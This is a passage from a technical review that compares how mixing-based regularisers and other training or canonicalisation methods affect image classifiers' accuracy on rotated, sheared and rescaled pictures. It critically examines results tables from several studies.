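| Scale 0.6 | 27.01% | 45.70% | 21.01% | 40.30% | 53.75% | 49.94% |
| Scale 0.8 | 64.91% | 70.62% | 65.38% | 69.63% | 76.06% | 74.66% |
| Scale 1.2 | 57.69% | 50.48% | 58.68% | 52.60% | 56.59% | 61.99% |
| Scale 1.4 | 30.60% | 21.34% | 34.06% | 22.41% | 22.93% | 33.66% |

The two versions of PatchUp have the best scores on every rotation and shear set. Hard PatchUp beats Manifold Mixup by 5.0 and 4.5 points on the two rotation sets, and Soft PatchUp beats it by 5.2 and 6.3 points on the two shear sets. These leads are much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which are at most 1 point on these sets.

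Clean accuracy explains little of this. Hard PatchUp is only 1 point better than Manifold Mixup on undeformed pictures. Puzzle Mix is 1.3 points worse than Manifold Mixup on undeformed pictures but 3.7 points better on rotations of up to 20 degrees. Manifold Mixup has the lowest retention of the six at that strength, 79.4%, against 85.3% for Puzzle Mix. So the choice of regulariser can change tolerance of rotation separately from general accuracy.

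Manifold Mixup ties with CutMix on rotations of up to 20 degrees but does better on larger ones. Between 20 and 40 degrees, the band formula gives it 26.6%, against 19.8% for CutMix and 30.5% for Hard PatchUp. It is also slightly ahead of Puzzle Mix and Soft PatchUp in that band.

Faramarzi and colleagues left an ordinarily trained network and Input Mixup out of the comparison because earlier work had already shown that Manifold Mixup and Puzzle Mix did better on deformed pictures. Their table therefore ranks the six methods but doesn't show whether any of them improves on ordinary training. The missing result can't be taken from Verma and colleagues, because the two studies' scores for Manifold Mixup differ by 4.5 points.

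### The seesaw between scales

The pattern is different in the scale rows, where methods that do well at 0.6 tend to do badly at 1.4. CutMix is 25 points ahead of Manifold Mixup at 0.6 and 13 points behind at 1.4. Only Hard PatchUp is near the top at both scales. A study that tested a single scale could have made CutMix look either excellent or poor, depending on the scale.

How to interpret the pattern depends on which end of the scale range enlarges the object, which Faramarzi and colleagues do not state. The Manifold Mixup column can help, because Verma and colleagues published accuracies for the same architecture with labelled directions. In their recipe, a value below 1 enlarges the object. If PatchUp's numbers instead give the size of the object, scale 1.4 shows the central 71% of the picture's width, which lies between the 60% and 80% zoom-ins of Verma and colleagues. Scale 0.6 corresponds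 to a 167% zoom-out. A straight line through the neighbouring published values then gives a predicted accuracy under each reading.

| PatchUp's scale | Manifold Mixup's accuracy there | Verma and colleagues, if below 1 enlarges | Verma and colleagues, if below 1 shrinks (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.0% | 11.5% | 21% |
| 0.8 | 65.4% | 52.7% | 59% |
| 1.2 | 58.7% | 63.6% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 34.1% | 45.3% | 35% |

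The second reading is off by 2 points on average and the first by almost 10. Scale 0.6 in the PatchUp table therefore most likely means a shrunken object, the opposite of the "60% rescale" in the Manifold Mixup paper. Matching the two tables by scale number would compare zoom-ins with zoom-outs.

On this reading, CutMix and both versions of PatchUp are far better than Manifold Mixup on strongly shrunken objects, while CutMix and Puzzle Mix are poor on enlarged ones. A plausible reason for the gap on shrunken objects is that a network trained with CutMix often has to recognise an object while unrelated content fills much of the frame, as the black border does around a shrunken picture. This does not explain the poor results on enlarged objects.

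### Catch-up Mix and AlignMixup

Catch-up Mix is based on how filters learned when its developers trained an 18-layer network on bird photographs. Some filters soon responded strongly while others lagged behind. By the 120th pass through the data, the network classified 95.8% of its training pictures correctly, and the loss was so small that the weak filters received almost no gradient. They stayed weak, and the finished network relied on a few strong filters.

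The remedy is to train on mixtures that leave out the strong responses. The program picks a random layer, measures how strongly each filter responds to each of two pictures, and divides each response by the total for that picture. It then compares the two pictures filter by filter. Suppose a layer has four filters, with response strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 2 for a ship and 2, 2, 8 and 4 for a dog. Both totals are 16, so the strengths can be compared directly. The ship depends more on the first two filters, and the dog on the last two. With λ = 0.5, the mixture takes the last two feature maps from the ship and the first two from the dog. All four maps now have a strength of 2, and the network has to identify both objects from weak responses. The program splits the label according to λ, as in Manifold Mixup, and uses CutMix at the input layer.

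In the developers' tests on undeformed Tiny-ImageNet pictures, swapping the weak filters worked better than swapping filters at random. Accuracy was 63.0% with ordinary training, 61.2% with random swapping, and 68.4% when filters were chosen by strength, without CutMix at the input.

*Catch-Up Mix* compares eleven training methods on deformed Tiny-ImageNet pictures, all with an 18-layer network trained for 1,200 epochs. One of them, AlignMixup, refines Manifold Mixup. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenMixup*, classify it as interpolating by optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the best overall match between two sets of items. Here the items are positions in the two pictures' feature maps, so the program can average a dog's head with a cat's head even if they lie in different corners. The table shows seven of the eleven methods.

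| Training | Undeformed | Rotation up to 20° | Rotation up to 40° | Zoom 60% | Zoom 80% | Zoom 120% | Zoom 140% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.02% | 53.96% | 42.99% | 20.41% | 47.51% | 50.67% | 40.76% |
| Input Mixup | 64.68% | 53.20% | 42.45% | 17.88% | 47.14% | 52.54% | 43.43% |
| CutMix | 65.42% | 56.63% | 45.13% | 12.69% | 44.72% | 47.43% | 38.65% |
| Puzzle Mix | 67.02% | 53.93% | 40.90% | 9.26% | 38.94% | 47.10% | 36.43% |
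| Manifold Mixup | 64.54% | 54.37% | 43.65% | 15.51% | 46.32% | 49.78% | 39.12% |
| AlignMixup | 65.97% | 54.87% | 43.62% | 12.36% | 46.07% | 53.55% | 42.57% |
| Catch-up Mix | 69.27% | 60.20% | 47.87% | 24.03% | 55.46% | 58.34% | 48.32% |

This is the least favourable result for Manifold Mixup. On rotations of up to 20 degrees, it beats ordinary training by 0.4 points, less than the sampling error of a test set of 10,000 pictures. Its retention is 84.2%, against 85.6% for ordinary training. On shears, it gains 1.6 points at the smaller strength and 1.8 at the larger, but it does worse than ordinary training at all four zooms.

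AlignMixup matches positions before averaging, which makes little difference to the result for rotation. It gains 0.9 points over ordinary training on 20-degree rotations, 3 to 4 points on shears and 2 to 3 points on zoom-outs.

Catch-up Mix scored 1 to 8 points above the next best method on every deformed set. Most of this lead seems to come from its clean accuracy, which was also the highest. Under the fixed-odds assumption used earlier for Manifold Mixup, an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy (69.27%) would score 60.8% on rotations of up to 20 degrees, 25.3% on the 60% zoom and 47.7% on the 140% zoom. Catch-up Mix scored 60.2%, 24.0% and 48.3%, and it was within about 2 points of the prediction on all eight deformed sets. It is the best choice in the table for deformed pictures, but these figures are not evidence that using more filters makes a network specifically tolerant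 of deformation.

The developers correctly say the method succeeds on all the deformations, and they attribute this to its balanced use of filters. They did not test that explanation on deformed pictures. One test would be to train a larger ordinary network to the same clean accuracy and compare the two.

### MixupE

MixupE strengthens Input Mixup with an explicit penalty. Zou and colleagues had shown that Input Mixup acts on the slopes of the network's output, as described earlier, but sometimes steepens a slope instead of flattening it. MixupE adds the absolute value of the first-order slope term, which can't become negative, to the loss. Computing the slopes for every pixel would be slow, so they replace the term for each undeformed training picture with

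(*y* − *p*(*x*))ᵀ *s*(*x*),

where *y* is the label, *p*(*x*) the predicted probabilities and *s*(*x*) the scores from which the network computes them. The replacement is exact only if the average training picture is zero, which subtracting the mean ensures, and if the scores grow in proportion to the picture. A network without constant terms whose only non-linear rule is to replace negative sums with zero meets the second condition. Most practical networks meet it only roughly.

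The penalty needs a second pass through the network with unmixed pictures, which makes training about 1.3 times slower on ImageNet. On undeformed CIFAR-100 pictures, a 50-layer network had an error of 24.7% with ordinary training, 23.0% with Input Mixup, 22.4% with the penalty alone and 20.2% with both.

The deformation test is much weaker evidence because Zou and colleagues compared scores from their own 18-layer network, trained for 400 epochs, with scores they copied from Verma and colleagues, whose 34-layer networks trained for 1,200 epochs.

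| Test set | Input Mixup, α = 1 (copied) | Manifold Mixup (copied) | MixupE (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 20° | 55.55% | 60.08% | 62.23% |
| Rotation up to 40° | 37.73% | 42.13% | 43.08% |
| Shear up to 28.6° | 58.16% | 62.85% | 63.94% |
| Shear up to 57.3° | 39.34% | 44.27% | 43.87% |
| Zoom-in 60% | 13.75% | 11.49% | 15.66% |
| Zoom-in 80% | 52.18% | 52.70% | 54.22% |
| Zoom-out 120% | 60.02% | 63.59% | 61.39% |
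| Zoom-out 140% | 41.81% | 45.29% | 36.58% |

Zou and colleagues present the shorter training as a handicap that MixupE overcame. That may be right, but a shallower network trained for less time could also differ from the copied ones for reasons unrelated to the penalty. They trained no ordinary, Input Mixup or Manifold Mixup network under the new conditions, and they don't report the 18-layer network's clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate its retention.

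Even taken at face value, most of MixupE's leads over Manifold Mixup are 1 to 2 points, and the choice of test pictures alone can produce much larger differences. The largest gap in the table is at the 140% zoom-out, where MixupE trails Manifold Mixup by 8.7 points and Input Mixup by 5.2. The paper's discussion of the results doesn't mention either zoom-out.

### Mixing two views of the same picture

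Das and Zhong (2023), in *ViewMix*, applied cutting and pasting to self-supervised training. In this kind of training, a network learns without labels to produce similar outputs for two altered copies, or views, of the same picture. CutMix suits this poorly, because pasting a piece of a dog into a view of a ship means the two views no longer match. When Das and Zhong added CutMix to SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.2% to 67.0%. ViewMix instead pastes a piece of one view into another view of the same picture, so there is no label to divide.

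The ViewMix experiments used 18-layer networks trained with five self-supervised methods. The networks were then frozen, and a final linear layer was trained on undeformed pictures. Neither training stage included rotations. On randomly rotated test pictures, ViewMix raised accuracy for all five methods, by 2.9 to 6.6 points. On quarter turns it raised accuracy by 1.9 to 4.8 points, although accuracy stayed between 37% and 42%. Adding cutout instead changed accuracy on random rotations by −0.7 to +2.4 points.

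ViewMix also raised clean accuracy, but only by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Under the fixed-odds assumption, every method still has an unexplained gain on random rotations, about 4 points for two of them and about 1 point for the other three. This is some of the better evidence that mixing can help with rotation itself. But Das and Zhong do not report the range of angles or the spread between runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain and the small differences could be noise.

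### Why the same method gets different figures

On CIFAR-100 with a 34-layer network, Manifold Mixup scored 60.1% on rotations of up to 20 degrees in the original study and 64.6% in the PatchUp study. The second figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The gap is about eight times that deviation, too large to be explained by random variation between runs.

The training differed slightly, with Verma and colleagues using α = 2 and 1,200 epochs and Faramarzi and colleagues using α = 1.5 and 2,000 epochs. Their clean accuracies were 81.65% and 81.28% respectively, so the second set of networks was not better in general. The unchanged decimals in the original deformation figures suggest that they came from the 2018 networks, which had a clean accuracy of 79.6%. If so, under the fixed-odds assumption, a network with a clean accuracy of 81.28% would be expected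 to score 62.6%, which would account for a little over half of the gap.

The test pictures are the most likely cause of the rest of the gap. Neither Faramarzi and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues state their interpolation rule or how they filled the corners of rotated pictures. The gap is 4.5 points for rotations of up to 20 degrees, 3.5 for up to 40, 3.0 for the milder shears and 0.3 for the stronger ones. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the resampling damaged pictures that were otherwise still recognisable.

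Differences between the studies' baselines add to the confusion, even on undeformed pictures. Four studies trained the same 18-layer architecture on CIFAR-100, and three of them also trained it on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Study and image set | Ordinary training | Input Mixup | Manifold Mixup | Manifold Mixup minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 75.99% | 77.89% | 79.66% | +3.7 |
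| Faramarzi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 75.38% | 77.67% | 78.60% | +3.2 |
| *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, CIFAR-100 | 76.47% | 77.51% | 78.38% | +1.9 |
| *Catch-Up Mix*, CIFAR-100 | 77.02% | 80.74% | 80.68% | +3.7 |
| Verma and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 55.52% | 56.47% | 58.70% | +3.2 |
| *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, Tiny-ImageNet | 56.46% | 56.65% | 58.79% | +2.3 |
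| *Catch-Up Mix*, Tiny-ImageNet | 63.02% | 64.68% | 64.54% | +1.5 |

The third study, *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations* (2024), extends mixing to several blends per pair of pictures and uses the older methods as baselines. In *Catch-Up Mix*, ordinary training on Tiny-ImageNet scores 7.5 points higher than in the original study, more than any mixing method gained there. Comparing the baseline from one paper with the method from another could therefore show an improvement of 9 points or a loss of 4.

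Faramarzi and colleagues also confirmed that the mixing strength has to suit the dataset. Input Mixup, Manifold Mixup and Puzzle Mix all did worse than no mixing on Tiny-ImageNet when they used the α that works on CIFAR.

Agreement between papers can also mislead, because some tables repeat old numbers instead of reporting new runs. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) lists Manifold Mixup at 79.66% for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-100 after 1,200 epochs, which matches Verma and colleagues' figure to the second decimal. The same column lists Input Mixup at 78.90% after 200 epochs and CutMix at 76.80% after 1,200, so a ranking based on it would partly reflect differences in training schedules.

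### Which conclusions hold up

Manifold Mixup's most consistent gain is on undeformed pictures, where it beat ordinary training by 1.5 to 3.7 points in every row of the table above. Its lead over Input Mixup is less consistent, at 0.9 to 2.2 points in the first three studies but none in *Catch-Up Mix*, where the two were level on both image sets.

Manifold Mixup's gain on rotated pictures shrinks from 7.1 points at 20 degrees in the original study to 0.4 in the only later study with an ordinarily trained network for comparison. The difference in image sets may be the main reason. Ordinary training kept 86% of its accuracy at 20 degrees on the 64-pixel pictures of Tiny-ImageNet, against 69% on CIFAR-100, which left much less to recover. In both studies Manifold Mixup fell below the fixed-odds prediction, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, so neither study shows that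 it tolerates small rotations better than its clean accuracy would predict.

The original paper's zoom-out gain did not carry over to Tiny-ImageNet. At 140%, a gain of 26.0 points on CIFAR-100 became a loss of 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. Ordinary training kept only 25% of its accuracy at that strength on CIFAR-100, but 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. The large drop that mixing reduced therefore seems specific to a particular combination of image set and training recipe. Input Mixup still gained 2.7 points at that zoom, which fits the earlier finding that blending pixels helped more with shrunken pictures than blending hidden layers did.

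The weakness on enlarged pictures recurred, and it affected more methods than Manifold Mixup. On Tiny-ImageNet, all nine mixing methods other than Catch-up Mix scored below ordinary training at both the 60% and the 80% zoom. At 60%, Puzzle Mix was less than half as accurate as ordinary training. These are zoom-ins if *Catch-Up Mix* follows the zoom convention of Verma and colleagues, as its labels suggest. In that case, the result agrees with the PatchUp study, where CutMix and Puzzle Mix scored poorly on what are probably enlarged pictures. Someone who expects objects closer to the camera than in training should therefore test a mixing method before adopting it.

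Rankings among the mixing methods are unreliable. Puzzle Mix beat Manifold Mixup by 3.7 points on small rotations in one study and lost by 0.4 in the other. CutMix tied with it in one and won by 2.3 points in the other. PatchUp and Catch-up Mix each came first on rotation in the paper that introduced it, but neither paper's deformation table includes the other method.

### Newer methods, ImageNet and transformers

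Papers on mixing methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly test robustness to changes other than rotations, shears and zooms. *TdAttenMix* (2025), which uses an attention model to choose the regions to mix, reports tests on images with parts hidden and on two sets of unfamiliar images. *MergeMix* (2025) tests vision transformers on images with parts hidden and measures how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

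*MergeMix* reports how well a small transformer classified partly hidden ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture hidden, the transformer scored 67.9% after ordinary training, 71.9% after Input Mixup and 72.9% after CutMix, and these leads are close to the ones on whole pictures. With 80% hidden, Input Mixup had lost its lead (51.5% against 51.7%), but CutMix was still 4.3 points ahead. This supports the idea that CutMix teaches a network to classify from a small visible part. These results can't replace a rotation or zoom test, because occlusion leaves the visible parts upright and at their usual size.

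Some newer methods also combine mixing with augmentation. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) cuts out informative patches a half or a quarter of the picture's width, blends in some fractal texture, rotates them by up to 30 degrees, enlarges them to full size and blends them back into the same picture. Its robustness tests include hidden parts and malicious pixel changes. Rotations of up to 20 degrees would not count as unseen for a network trained this way, because the training pictures already contain faint rotated copies of their own content. The same applies to moderate zoom-ins.

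The biggest remaining gap is in tests on large images and transformers. The PatchUp, Catch-up Mix and MixupE studies trained networks on ImageNet, but none rotated, sheared or rescaled the ImageNet test pictures. With a 50-layer network, clean accuracy was 79.3% for Hard PatchUp, 77.5% for Manifold Mixup and 76.3% for ordinary training. MixupE raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer, from 79.1% with ordinary training to 80.4%. The Catch-up Mix study used its ImageNet network to detect objects from classes the network had never learned.

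The CIFAR results may not hold for these networks. The random crops of the usual ImageNet recipe should reduce the zoom-in problem, and transformers have neither the sliding filters nor the gradual downsampling of the networks tested here. The missing experiment would require no training. *Catch-Up Mix* lists six rival methods with public ImageNet weights, including Manifold Mixup, and a tester could score them on rotated and shrunken versions of the 50,000 validation images.

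## Other ways to gain robustness

Other methods improve robustness more than Manifold Mixup does, but nearly all of them require knowing the deformation in advance. For example, if a camera tilts by up to 30 degrees, an engineer can train the classifier on tilted images or correct the tilt before classifying. When the deformation is unknown, only general-purpose regularisers remain, and there is little evidence that they help.

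### Weight decay, dropout and adversarial training

The usual amount of weight decay doesn't protect against rotation. Most of the networks in the deformation tests described so far probably used weight decay already. Verma and colleagues set it to 0.0001, and the accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-100 network still fell from 76% to 53% on rotations of up to 20 degrees. Yang and colleagues set it to 0.0002 for a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. That network classified 92.1% of undeformed test pictures correctly, but only 9.5% of the pictures stayed correct under all 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 3 pixels).

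Neither group varied the dose or tried dropout in its deformation tests, so the effect of a stronger dose, or of dropout, remains open.

The missing experiment would need only a few training runs with different settings, scored on the same saved test files, and no new images.

Adversarial training is the only general-purpose method in this section that has been tested directly on geometric transformations. At each step, it searches for a tiny change to the pixel values that raises the loss, then trains on the altered image. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues trained this way handled rotations and shifts about as badly as an ordinary one, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 12 percentage points lower.

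A typical pixel attack alters each colour value by a few per cent, whereas rotating a CIFAR picture by 10 degrees moves its outer parts by about three pixels, which can turn a black pixel beside an outline white. Yang and colleagues also point out that each picture belongs to one family of slightly rotated copies, all with the same label, but lies within the pixel neighbourhoods of many other pictures. Resisting pixel changes can therefore conflict with clean accuracy in a way that tolerating small rotations need not.

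Newer evidence is indirect. Jiao and colleagues tested a pretrained transformer, ViT-B/16, on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that vary in the pose, background and appearance of objects. The model scored 36.1%. After fine-tuning with two methods that use adversarial training, it scored 33.6% and 36.7%, and its clean accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.7 points. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 36.6%, so adversarial training had no visible benefit.

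### Random deformations, the worst of ten, and a penalty

The obvious remedy for a known deformation is to train on it. With random augmentation, the program draws a new angle and shift for every picture at every step. Worst-of-*k* training is harder on the network. The program draws *k* random deformations *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ of each picture, computes the loss for each copy, and trains on the copy with the highest loss:

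minimise the average of maxⱼ ℓ(*f*(*g*ⱼ·*x*), *y*).

With *k* = 1, this is random augmentation.

Both methods teach the network the right label for each copy separately. A penalty can also reward agreement between a picture and its copy. One that Yang and colleagues tested uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

loss = ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) + λ Σ_c *p*_c(*x*′) ln( *p*_c(*x*′) / *p*_c(*x*) ).

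Here *x*′ is the deformed copy of *x*, *p*_c is the predicted probability of class *c*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the network gives an upright ship the probabilities 0.8 for ship, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for vulture, and gives the rotated copy 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The cross-entropy on the copy is −ln 0.4 = 0.92. The divergence is 0.4 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 5 + 0.1 ln 1 = 0.53, so with λ = 1 the loss is 1.44. The divergence is zero whenever the two predictions match, even if both are wrong, so the loss still needs the cross-entropy term.

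Yang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The worst-case figures cover the same 775 combinations. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, clean | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
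| Worst of 10 | 91.8% | 71.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Worst of 10, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

The penalty on a single random copy did slightly better in the worst case than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and it needs about a third of the computing. If a forward or a backward pass through the network counts as one unit, random augmentation takes 2 units per picture, the penalty on a random copy about 4, and worst-of-10 training about 12. Raising *k* from 10 to 20 with the penalty gained only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and took roughly three times the training time.

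These gains are hard to compare with those of Manifold Mixup, because Verma and colleagues measured average rather than worst-case accuracy. But average accuracy can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, so the last network in the table must average at least 77.5% over the same grid. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues scored 60.9% on random combinations from the same ranges. The gain in average accuracy is therefore at least about 16 points, about twice what Manifold Mixup achieved on rotated CIFAR-100 pictures, though the two CIFAR-10 networks are not identical.

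Two features of the experiment make the results look better than they should. The training and test deformations came from the same ranges, so no test deformation fell outside the training ranges. Yang and colleagues also chose λ by its worst-case score on the test set. The second problem is probably minor, since they found that a wide range of λ beat training without a penalty, and the gains of 6 and 15 points are far larger than choosing λ this way would normally produce. A finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered the worst-case figures on CIFAR-10 by 1 to 3 points.

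On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy was 5.1%. Random augmentation raised it to 28.5% and worst-of-10 training to 38.2%. The best result, 52.6%, came from penalising the squared distance between the network's outputs for an image and its transformed copy, with each copy found by five steps of gradient search. Gradient search worked well for choosing training examples, although it is a poor way to find a network's failures, as described earlier.

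### What training on deformations costs on clean pictures

On CIFAR-10, every method in the table lowered clean accuracy, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. On SVHN, all but plain random augmentation raised it, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. A theorem by Yang and colleagues helps to explain the difference. If all rotated copies of a picture have the same label, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss, so tolerance for rotation does not reduce clean accuracy. If the natural pictures also include all those rotations, the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant to them.

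House numbers come at many angles, so an SVHN network benefits from learning to ignore the angle. CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly upright, so a network trained on them has less to gain. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent every invariant function, so it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy for a 32-layer network trained on 50,000 pictures.

The loss in clean accuracy is partly avoidable. When Yang and colleagues trained on both the original pictures and their worst-of-10 copies, without a regularisation penalty, clean accuracy rose to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.2% to 73.0% on CIFAR-100. Worst-case accuracy was 68.1% and 35.9%, about 2 to 3 points lower than with the copies alone. Someone whose pictures are mostly upright may well prefer this trade-off.

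### Penalising a change of evidence

The method of Jiao and colleagues, from July 2026, rests on a different idea. A network might name a motorcycle correctly from its wheels in one picture and from the road in a rotated copy. Their regulariser penalises such switches. It fine-tunes a pretrained network as follows:

1. The program cuts a picture into 16 regions and adds them one at a time to a blank image, each time choosing the region that most improves a score for how well the visible regions support the network's answer. It stops when the visible part alone gives that answer a score of 0.7.
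2. It deforms the picture and works out where each chosen region has moved.
3. It repeats the steps on the deformed picture and adds to the loss whenever another region scores higher than the one that should come next.

For one step and one competing region, the addition is

max(0, *q*(other) − *q*(expected) + δ),

where *q* is the score with that region added and δ is a safety margin. A second term grows if the expected regions together fail to reach the stopping score. The program applies the penalty only to pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a compact area, and only at every twentieth training step. Even so, one pass through ImageNet with ViT-B/16 took 5.4 hours on one graphics processor, against 2.6 without the penalty.

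The test used rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees in both directions, four corner warps, rescaling by factors of 0.5 to 0.8, and crops taken from different parts of an enlarged picture.

| Network | Undeformed | Cropped | Rotated | Warped | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 72.6% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, with penalty | 80.2% | 72.6% | 68.3% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 78.9% |
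| ConvNeXt-B, with penalty | 83.5% | 77.9% | 75.2% | 80.8% | 79.7% |

All the gains are below one point, and the newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, did slightly worse on rotated pictures with the penalty. Jiao and colleagues give no spread between runs and don't say whether the baseline networks had the same two extra passes through the data. They also say the method improves ViT-B/16 under every deformation, but the table they cite has no results for those deformations. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-B raised accuracy on rotated pictures by 7.7 points, more than ten times the penalty's largest gain on them.

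### Does training on one deformation protect against others?

If it did, an engineer could train on rotations and stop worrying about zooms. The evidence points the other way.

Dinh and Deny's plain network lost more than 40 points of accuracy one step outside its trained range of rotations. They also trained it on shifts along one axis at a time, horizontal or vertical, and tested it on both at once. Accuracy fell quickly away from the trained shifts, so training on each kind of shift separately did not make the network robust to the two combined. A stronger network might extrapolate further.

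The convolutional networks of Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their ordinary network trained on shifts of up to four pixels, more than the three in the test, but its worst-case accuracy was only 9.5% once the test also included rotation. Even a network designed to treat quarter turns alike reached only 16.9% on CIFAR-10 when it trained without small rotations. Its design does not cover angles between quarter turns, such as 20 degrees.

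Jiao and colleagues may provide another example, but they leave unclear whether their training used only flips. If it did, training on flips raised one network's score on rotated pictures by 0.7 points and slightly lowered the other's.

Neither group trained on rotation alone and then tested on zoom, so neither measured how much robustness carries over from one to the other. Until someone shows otherwise for a particular network, it is safer to treat every kind, range and combination of deformations missing from training as unseen. Dinh and Deny, citing earlier theory, add that augmentation works best when the training angles cover the whole test range evenly.

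### Undoing the deformation before classifying

Engineers may be unable to retrain a classifier because they have only the finished model or no rights to its training data. A program can instead try to return each picture to its usual pose before passing it to the unchanged classifier. Researchers call this canonicalisation.

Lindner and colleagues do this by search. They need a score *S* that is low for pictures resembling the training set and high for unfamiliar ones. The program looks for the deformation *g* that makes the corrected picture most familiar,

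*g** = the *g* with the lowest *S*(*g*⁻¹·*x*),

and classifies (*g**)⁻¹·*x*. They compared about twenty scores, and those that measure distance to stored training examples worked best. For a rotation test on ImageNet classes, the steps were:

1. Run about 86,000 training pictures through the network once and store their features.
2. Turn the test picture to 17 evenly spaced angles and run each version through the network.
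3. For each version, measure the distance from its features to the nearest stored features of the class that the network predicts.
4. Keep the version with the smallest distance and return its predicted class.

On the benchmark of rotated objects described at the start, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.0% to 60.7%. Averaging the predictions over 16 rotations, which needs no stored features, gave 54.9%. Choosing the angle by a score computed from the classifier's raw outputs gave 48.3%, almost no gain. A network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so its confidence is a poor guide to an image's correct orientation.

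Averaging the features over the whole picture, as a classifier's last layers usually do, gave a result of 57.8%, while keeping a coarse 3 by 3 map of positions gave 60.7%.

When rotation, shear and scale all vary, trying every combination is impractical. Lindner and colleagues instead limited the search to the equivalent of 60 forward passes per picture. Their program uses most of these to test random deformations and the rest to refine the best candidates by gradient steps. This simple search matched or beat more elaborate ones on most of their image sets.

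### The price on upright pictures, and the gate

A search can do harm when nothing needs correcting, because it may find a wrong pose that looks more familiar, and resampling alone blurs the picture. Lindner and colleagues measured this harm by comparing the search with classifiers that they retrained on the same deformations: any rotation, shears by a factor of up to 0.5, and scales between 1/1.8 and 1.8.

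| Image set | Retrained, clean | Retrained, deformed | Search, clean | Search, deformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 89.8% |
| EMNIST letters and digits | 83.2% | 82.1% | 64.4% | 56.1% |
| TU Berlin sketches | 42.4% | 40.7% | 34.0% | 28.1% |

Retraining wins every comparison, by 9 to 26 points on deformed pictures. On clean EMNIST pictures the search is almost 19 points behind.

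Their remedy is a gate with two conditions. The program searches only if the original picture's score exceeds a threshold τ, and accepts the result only if it lowers the score:

use (*g**)⁻¹·*x* if *S*(*x*) > τ and *S*((*g**)⁻¹·*x*) < *S*(*x*); otherwise use *x*.

If τ is 0.6, an upright picture with a score of 0.4 goes straight to the classifier, which also saves the computation needed for the search. A tilted picture with a score of 0.9 goes through the search, and the program keeps the correction if it brings the score down to 0.5.

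With the gate, the classifier kept most of its clean accuracy on MNIST, EMNIST and a set of 3D objects and gained accuracy on deformed inputs, although less than when every picture went through the search. On the sketches, accuracy on clean inputs fell by about as much as accuracy on deformed inputs rose. Requiring a clear improvement in the score, rather than any improvement, helped there.

The gate still requires advance knowledge of the deformations. Lindner and colleagues choose τ on held-out pictures with the same deformations as the test, and they search the same ranges from which they drew those deformations. The rotated-object benchmark is also an easy case for the gate, because its unusual backgrounds mark every picture as unfamiliar. The gate might do worse on ordinary photographs, where a slightly tilted picture looks much like an upright one.

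### Lost corners and learned correction

Correcting a deformed picture can't restore what the deformation removed. Yang and colleagues trained one network to estimate a picture's rotation and shift and another to classify the corrected picture. When they corrected the deformed CIFAR-10 picture directly, worst-case accuracy was 44.9%. When they combined the deformation and its correction and applied both to the original picture in one step, it was 83.1%. Only a tester who has the original picture can use the second method. Most of the 38-point gap probably comes from losing corners that left the frame and from resampling twice. If the camera's full frame still exists, it is better to crop the corrected picture from that.

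Schmidt and Stober train a small network, as part of the system, to estimate a picture's pose and undo it before classification. Such networks normally need training pictures that share one pose, but photographs of moths and birds vary in pose. So every five passes through the data, Schmidt and Stober turn the 1% of training pictures with the highest loss towards the pose the small network has learned as normal.

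On rotated bird photographs, the system with realignment matched ordinary augmentation and beat the same system without realignment. On moths under rotation and zoom-out, it beat every rival except augmentation, which had trained on the deformations used in the test. Its accuracy on the moths was not highest for undeformed pictures, which suggests that it also altered pictures that needed no correction.

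### Searching with a diffusion process

A search over rotations, shears and scales can easily stop at a poor answer, because the score has many separate dips, much like the loss surfaces that Engstrom and colleagues plotted. Kim and colleagues address this with a method from February 2026 that borrows from image generators. They treat the unknown deformation as random, with probability

*p*(*g* | *x*) proportional to exp(−*E*(*g*⁻¹·*x*)),

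where the energy *E* is low for pictures that resemble the training data. The program then draws likely deformations from this distribution:

1. It starts from a random deformation.
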